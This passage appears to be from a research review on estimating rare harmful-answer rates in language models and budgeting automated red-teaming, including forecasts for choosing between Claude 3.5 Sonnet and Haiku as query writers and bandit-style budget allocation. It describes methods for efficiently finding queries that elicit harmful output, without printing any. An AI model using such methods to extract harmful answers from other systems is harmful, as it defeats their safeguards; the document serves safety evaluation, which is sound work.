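Pernice and Aranguri also start from an unsafe version of the model, but they measure a series of blends between it and the original. Harmful compliance is common in the less safe blends, and the logarithm of its rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. Extending that line gives an estimate for the original model. They tested the method on prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, predicting which would get a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method sorted the prompts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling did. They tested only one model, and the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

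Both methods need a model's weights or similar access, so a developer could compare two of its own models but not one of them with a competitor's closed model. They also need a separate unsafe version for each model, and if one version matches its model more closely than the other does, that model's estimate could be more accurate. The estimator's bias also matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found, on very small models, that the best estimator depended on whether underestimates were treated as worse than overestimates. A bias that is the same for both models distorts a comparison less than a smaller bias that differs between them.

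Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to make forecasts. They randomly split the 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If a fraction F of test requests have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1% of test requests exceed τ, the chance for 100 new requests is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set.

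This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set and the random split put rewordings of the same request in both. The formula also uses the observed test results without fitting a tail. If no test query exceeds τ, then F = 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any n, so two models that both pass the test get the same forecast.

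## Choosing which model should write the red-teaming queries

In automated red-teaming, the target model stays fixed and the developer chooses which model will write the queries. For the same money, a larger model writes fewer queries than a small one, but they are usually better. The developer wants the query with the highest elicitation probability, and either model might produce it.

### The break-even cost ratio

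Call the cheap model H and the expensive one S. One query from S costs as much as c queries from H, so a budget that buys n queries from H buys only n/c from S. S is the better choice if its tail line is higher at n/c than H's is at n:

α_S + β_S(ln n − ln c) > α_H + β_H ln n.

Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even cost ratio:

ln c = [(α_S − α_H) + (β_S − β_H) ln n]/β_S.

This value of c is the number of H queries that one S query is worth at that budget. If one S query costs more than that many H queries, the developer should use H.

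Suppose the tail lines are ψ = −4.0 + 0.20 ln n for H and ψ = −3.9 + 0.22 ln n for S (both invented). The budget buys 50,000 queries from H, and S costs ten times as much per query.

| Model | Queries | Forecast score | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50,000 | −1.84 | 0.0019 |
| S | 5,000 | −2.03 | 0.0005 |
| S, if it cost the same as H | 50,000 | −1.52 | 0.010 |

S has the higher and steeper line, and with equal numbers of queries it would find a query about five times as dangerous as H would. But S is the better choice only if its queries cost less than about 4.2 times as much as H's, so at ten times the price H is better. This break-even ratio rises with the budget because S's line is steeper, but slowly, reaching 10 only when the budget would buy about 670 million queries from H.

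Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in a real case. Queries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) had a higher worst-query risk than the same number written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their risk also grew faster. Jones and colleagues correctly forecast that ten times as many Haiku queries would still produce a higher worst-query risk.

A developer who wants to find any query above a fixed threshold might choose differently. For that goal, S is the better choice when such queries are more than c times as common among its queries as among H's. In the example, queries with an elicitation probability above 0.5 are about 11 times as common for S, so S is slightly more likely to find one, although the chance is below 1 in 50,000 with either model.

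The cost ratio should also include the cost of scoring each query, which is the same whichever model wrote it. Suppose a query from S costs ten times as much to write as one from H, and scoring any query costs twice as much as writing one with H. The full costs are then 12 and 3, and the ratio falls from 10 to 4. If the budget still covers 50,000 scored queries from H, S becomes the better choice. Scoring can easily make up most of the cost when it requires 100 sampled answers per query. Cheaper estimates of elicitation probability, such as those of Angell and colleagues, would move the ratio back toward the ratio of writing costs alone and so favor the cheaper model.

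### The Sonnet and Haiku test

Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), the expensive model, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cheap one, at finding the query most likely to produce one of the fixed harmful sentences from the misuse experiment. They took a trial of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 queries from each model and forecast which model would find the query with the higher probability if given the full budget. The budgets ranged from 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries, and the assumed cost ratios were 10, 20, 50 and 100. They left out combinations in which the budget would buy fewer Sonnet queries than the trial used.

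The forecasts identified the better model in 63% of settings. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right in 54%, and guessing at random in 50%. When the two models' true worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Anthropic's summary gives only the 79% figure, which it describes as the accuracy in settings where the choice is important.

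The overall gain is modest. Across the 223 settings that Jones and colleagues report, choosing by forecast was correct in about 20 more settings than the 54% baseline. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large if the settings were independent, but they reuse the same queries. One unusually effective Haiku query could decide the result for several budgets, cost ratios and trial sizes at once. The 223 settings therefore provide much less evidence than 223 separate experiments would, and the paper gives no margin of error.

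The paper gives the number of settings as 223, but the trial sizes, budgets and cost ratios it lists make only 144 combinations, and 123 of those satisfy the rule about the number of Sonnet queries. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and 223 could be a typing error for 123. With 123 settings, the gain would be about 11 correct choices.

The 79% is hard to interpret because Jones and colleagues don't report how many settings it covers or how well a simple baseline did in them. If Haiku was the better choice in four-fifths of those settings, always choosing it would have done just as well. The two accuracy figures also imply that if more than about 45% of the settings had such large differences, the forecasts did worse than a coin toss in the rest. A factor of 100 can also be unimportant in practice, because the probabilities of the fixed sentences are often tiny. A gap between one in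 a billion and one in a hundred billion would count as large.

Simpler rules might have been as accurate as the forecasts. Without fitting any lines, a developer could choose Sonnet when it costs 10 times as much as Haiku and Haiku when Sonnet costs 100 times as much, or could compare the models' best trial queries after allowing for cost. Jones and colleagues tested neither rule, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the tail lines.

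The paper reasonably defends the 63% on the grounds that a wrong choice matters little when the two models would find similarly dangerous queries. Luck also limits how often any forecast can pick the right model. In the invented example, H's best query would beat S's only about 71% of the time even if the developer knew both lines exactly. To judge how much the mistakes matter, we would need to know how much worst-query risk the developer misses by following the forecasts, compared with always using one model, but the paper reports only how often the choice was correct.

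### The cost of the trial

The test doesn't count the cost of the trial queries, which can take up much of the budget. If a Sonnet query costs 10 times as much as a Haiku query, 1,000 Sonnet trial queries cost as much as 10,000 Haiku queries, which is the entire smallest budget. The Sonnet trial would use up the whole budget in 8 of the 123 combinations and at least half of it in 29.

The best trial queries can still count toward the final result. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) treats trial samples similarly in reasoning problems, subtracting them from the total budget but keeping them in the final vote on each answer.

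Even if the developer reuses the trial queries, a large trial can use more of the budget than it is worth. In the invented example, 1,000 trial queries from S use up a fifth of the budget. If the developer correctly chooses H, the rest covers 40,000 H queries, including those from H's own trial. The forecast worst-query risk is then 0.0014, down from 0.0019 without the trial. A developer who skipped the trial and tossed a coin would get 0.0019 or 0.0005, an average of 0.0012. To beat that average, the trial would have to identify the right model at least 76% of the time.

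With 100 trial queries from each model, the required accuracy drops to 52%. But smaller trials give less reliable forecasts, and Jones and colleagues don't report how accurate the choices were at each trial size, so their results don't show which trial size, if any, would have been worth the queries it used.

### Forecasts of unequal length

Both trials contain m queries, but the cheap model's forecast extends to n queries and the expensive model's only to n/c. With 1,000 trial queries, a budget of 50,000 Haiku queries and a cost ratio of 10, the Haiku forecast extends to 50 times the trial size and the Sonnet forecast to five times.

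Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tend to be slightly too high, more so for longer forecasts. Haiku, the cheaper model, always has the longer forecast, so the bias should make it look better than it is. They don't report how many of the wrong choices favored Haiku, which would test this directly.

Schwarzer and Niekum's formula for the rank term can be used to estimate how much the bias could shift the choice. If the two lines have the same slope β, the bias favors the cheap model by 0.318β ln c, where c is the cost ratio. An expensive query worth ten cheap ones would then appear, on average, to be worth only about 5.7. At a cost ratio of 7, the average forecasts would favor the cheap model even though the expensive one is better.

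One remedy would be to spend the same amount on each model's trial instead of drawing the same number of queries. The cheap model would then get c times as many trial queries, and both forecasts would extend by the same factor. In the example, 100 queries from S and 1,000 from H would each cost 2% of the budget, and both forecasts would reach 50 times the size of their trials. If the slopes are equal, the average biases cancel. However, the ten highest of only 100 scores may not lie far enough into S's tail to estimate its slope accurately.

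### Other ways to divide a budget

Researchers had studied the choice between many samples from a small model and fewer from a large one before Jones and colleagues applied it to red-teaming. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the better model depended on the task and the computing budget. With equal computing, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model always solved more problems from a mathematics benchmark than the 70-billion-parameter version, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On competitive programming problems, the larger model almost always made better use of the computing. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) makes a similar comparison for generating training data, and sets the number of samples from each model by the ratio of their sizes. These results are a reason to measure both models on the red-teaming task instead of assuming that the stronger one justifies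 the extra computing per sample.

A model's general capability only partly predicts its value for red-teaming. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers on average, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. However, they compared attackers by number of attempts, not by cost. Their results therefore suggest that an expensive model's queries are better, but don't show whether they are worth the extra money.

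A developer can also adjust how it divides the budget as results arrive, rather than committing all of it after one trial. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2026; first published in 2014) gives an algorithm for dividing samples among several sources to find the single highest value. The algorithm samples every source a minimum number of times, then repeatedly picks the source with the highest plausible forecast of its maximum, updating the forecasts after each result. Every sample counts toward both the budget and the final maximum, so no separate trial is needed. Carpentier and Valko prove that, for large budgets, the expected maximum falls only negligibly short of what the best single source would have achieved.

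Carpentier and Valko's theory assumes heavy-tailed values. Elicitation scores with a Gumbel tail don't meet this assumption, but if their tail is straight with a slope below one, the transformed value e^ψ = 1/(−ln p) does. The same query has the highest value on either scale, so the method could in principle apply to red-teaming. It would need to account for differences in how much of the budget each sample uses, which Carpentier and Valko treat as equal. They also warn that the source with the heaviest tail often has a low average, so a developer who chooses a query-writing model by its average success rate could pick the wrong one.

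Work on red-teaming also supports learning during the search. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a system that learns which style of attack works best against a given target, and reports an advantage when the budget allows enough exploration. The same approach could choose between existing red-teaming methods, including human testers. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to order a fixed collection of attacks. Past success rates gave a good starting order, but when the target had new defenses they became less reliable and feedback from recent attempts became more valuable. A tail line fitted before the target's defenses changed could go out of date in the same way.

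The budget also has to cover repeated answers to the same query. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from repeated jailbreak attempts. In that model, spending everything on new variants is best if a repeated answer uses as much of the budget as a new variant, but a few answers per variant can be more efficient if repeats use less. However, a developer who wants to know a query's elicitation probability needs enough repeated answers to measure it.

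Those extra answers don't have to be spread evenly across prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. They then used the results and the content of the prompts to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail under further sampling. For the two models tested, the top-ranked tenth of these prompts contained about 25% and 19% of the failures that appeared in a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, compared with about 10% expected for a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well, so even a simple ranking can save a lot of sampling.

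The best place to use extra samples depends on what the developer wants to estimate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts the share of problems that a model will solve within a given number of attempts, so it shifts samples toward the problems with the lowest success rates. For the Gumbel-tail method, extra samples should go to the queries with the highest elicitation scores, because only those scores affect the line it fits. In both cases, a red-teamer who concentrates samples too early could leave some queries untested and miss the most important one. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an adaptive method had tried only about half the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark after using enough samples to test each one twice.

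Tail lines also assume that the queries are independent draws from a fixed source, but many red-teaming systems revise their queries after seeing the target's replies. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares such an adaptive attacker with one that uses the same amount of computing on independent queries, and reports that more computing helps both. The adaptive attacker's later queries come from a different distribution than its early ones, so a line fitted to the early queries may underestimate what it will eventually find. To compare two adaptive attackers, a developer could treat each complete run as one draw and fit the line to the best score from each run, but this would require many more queries.
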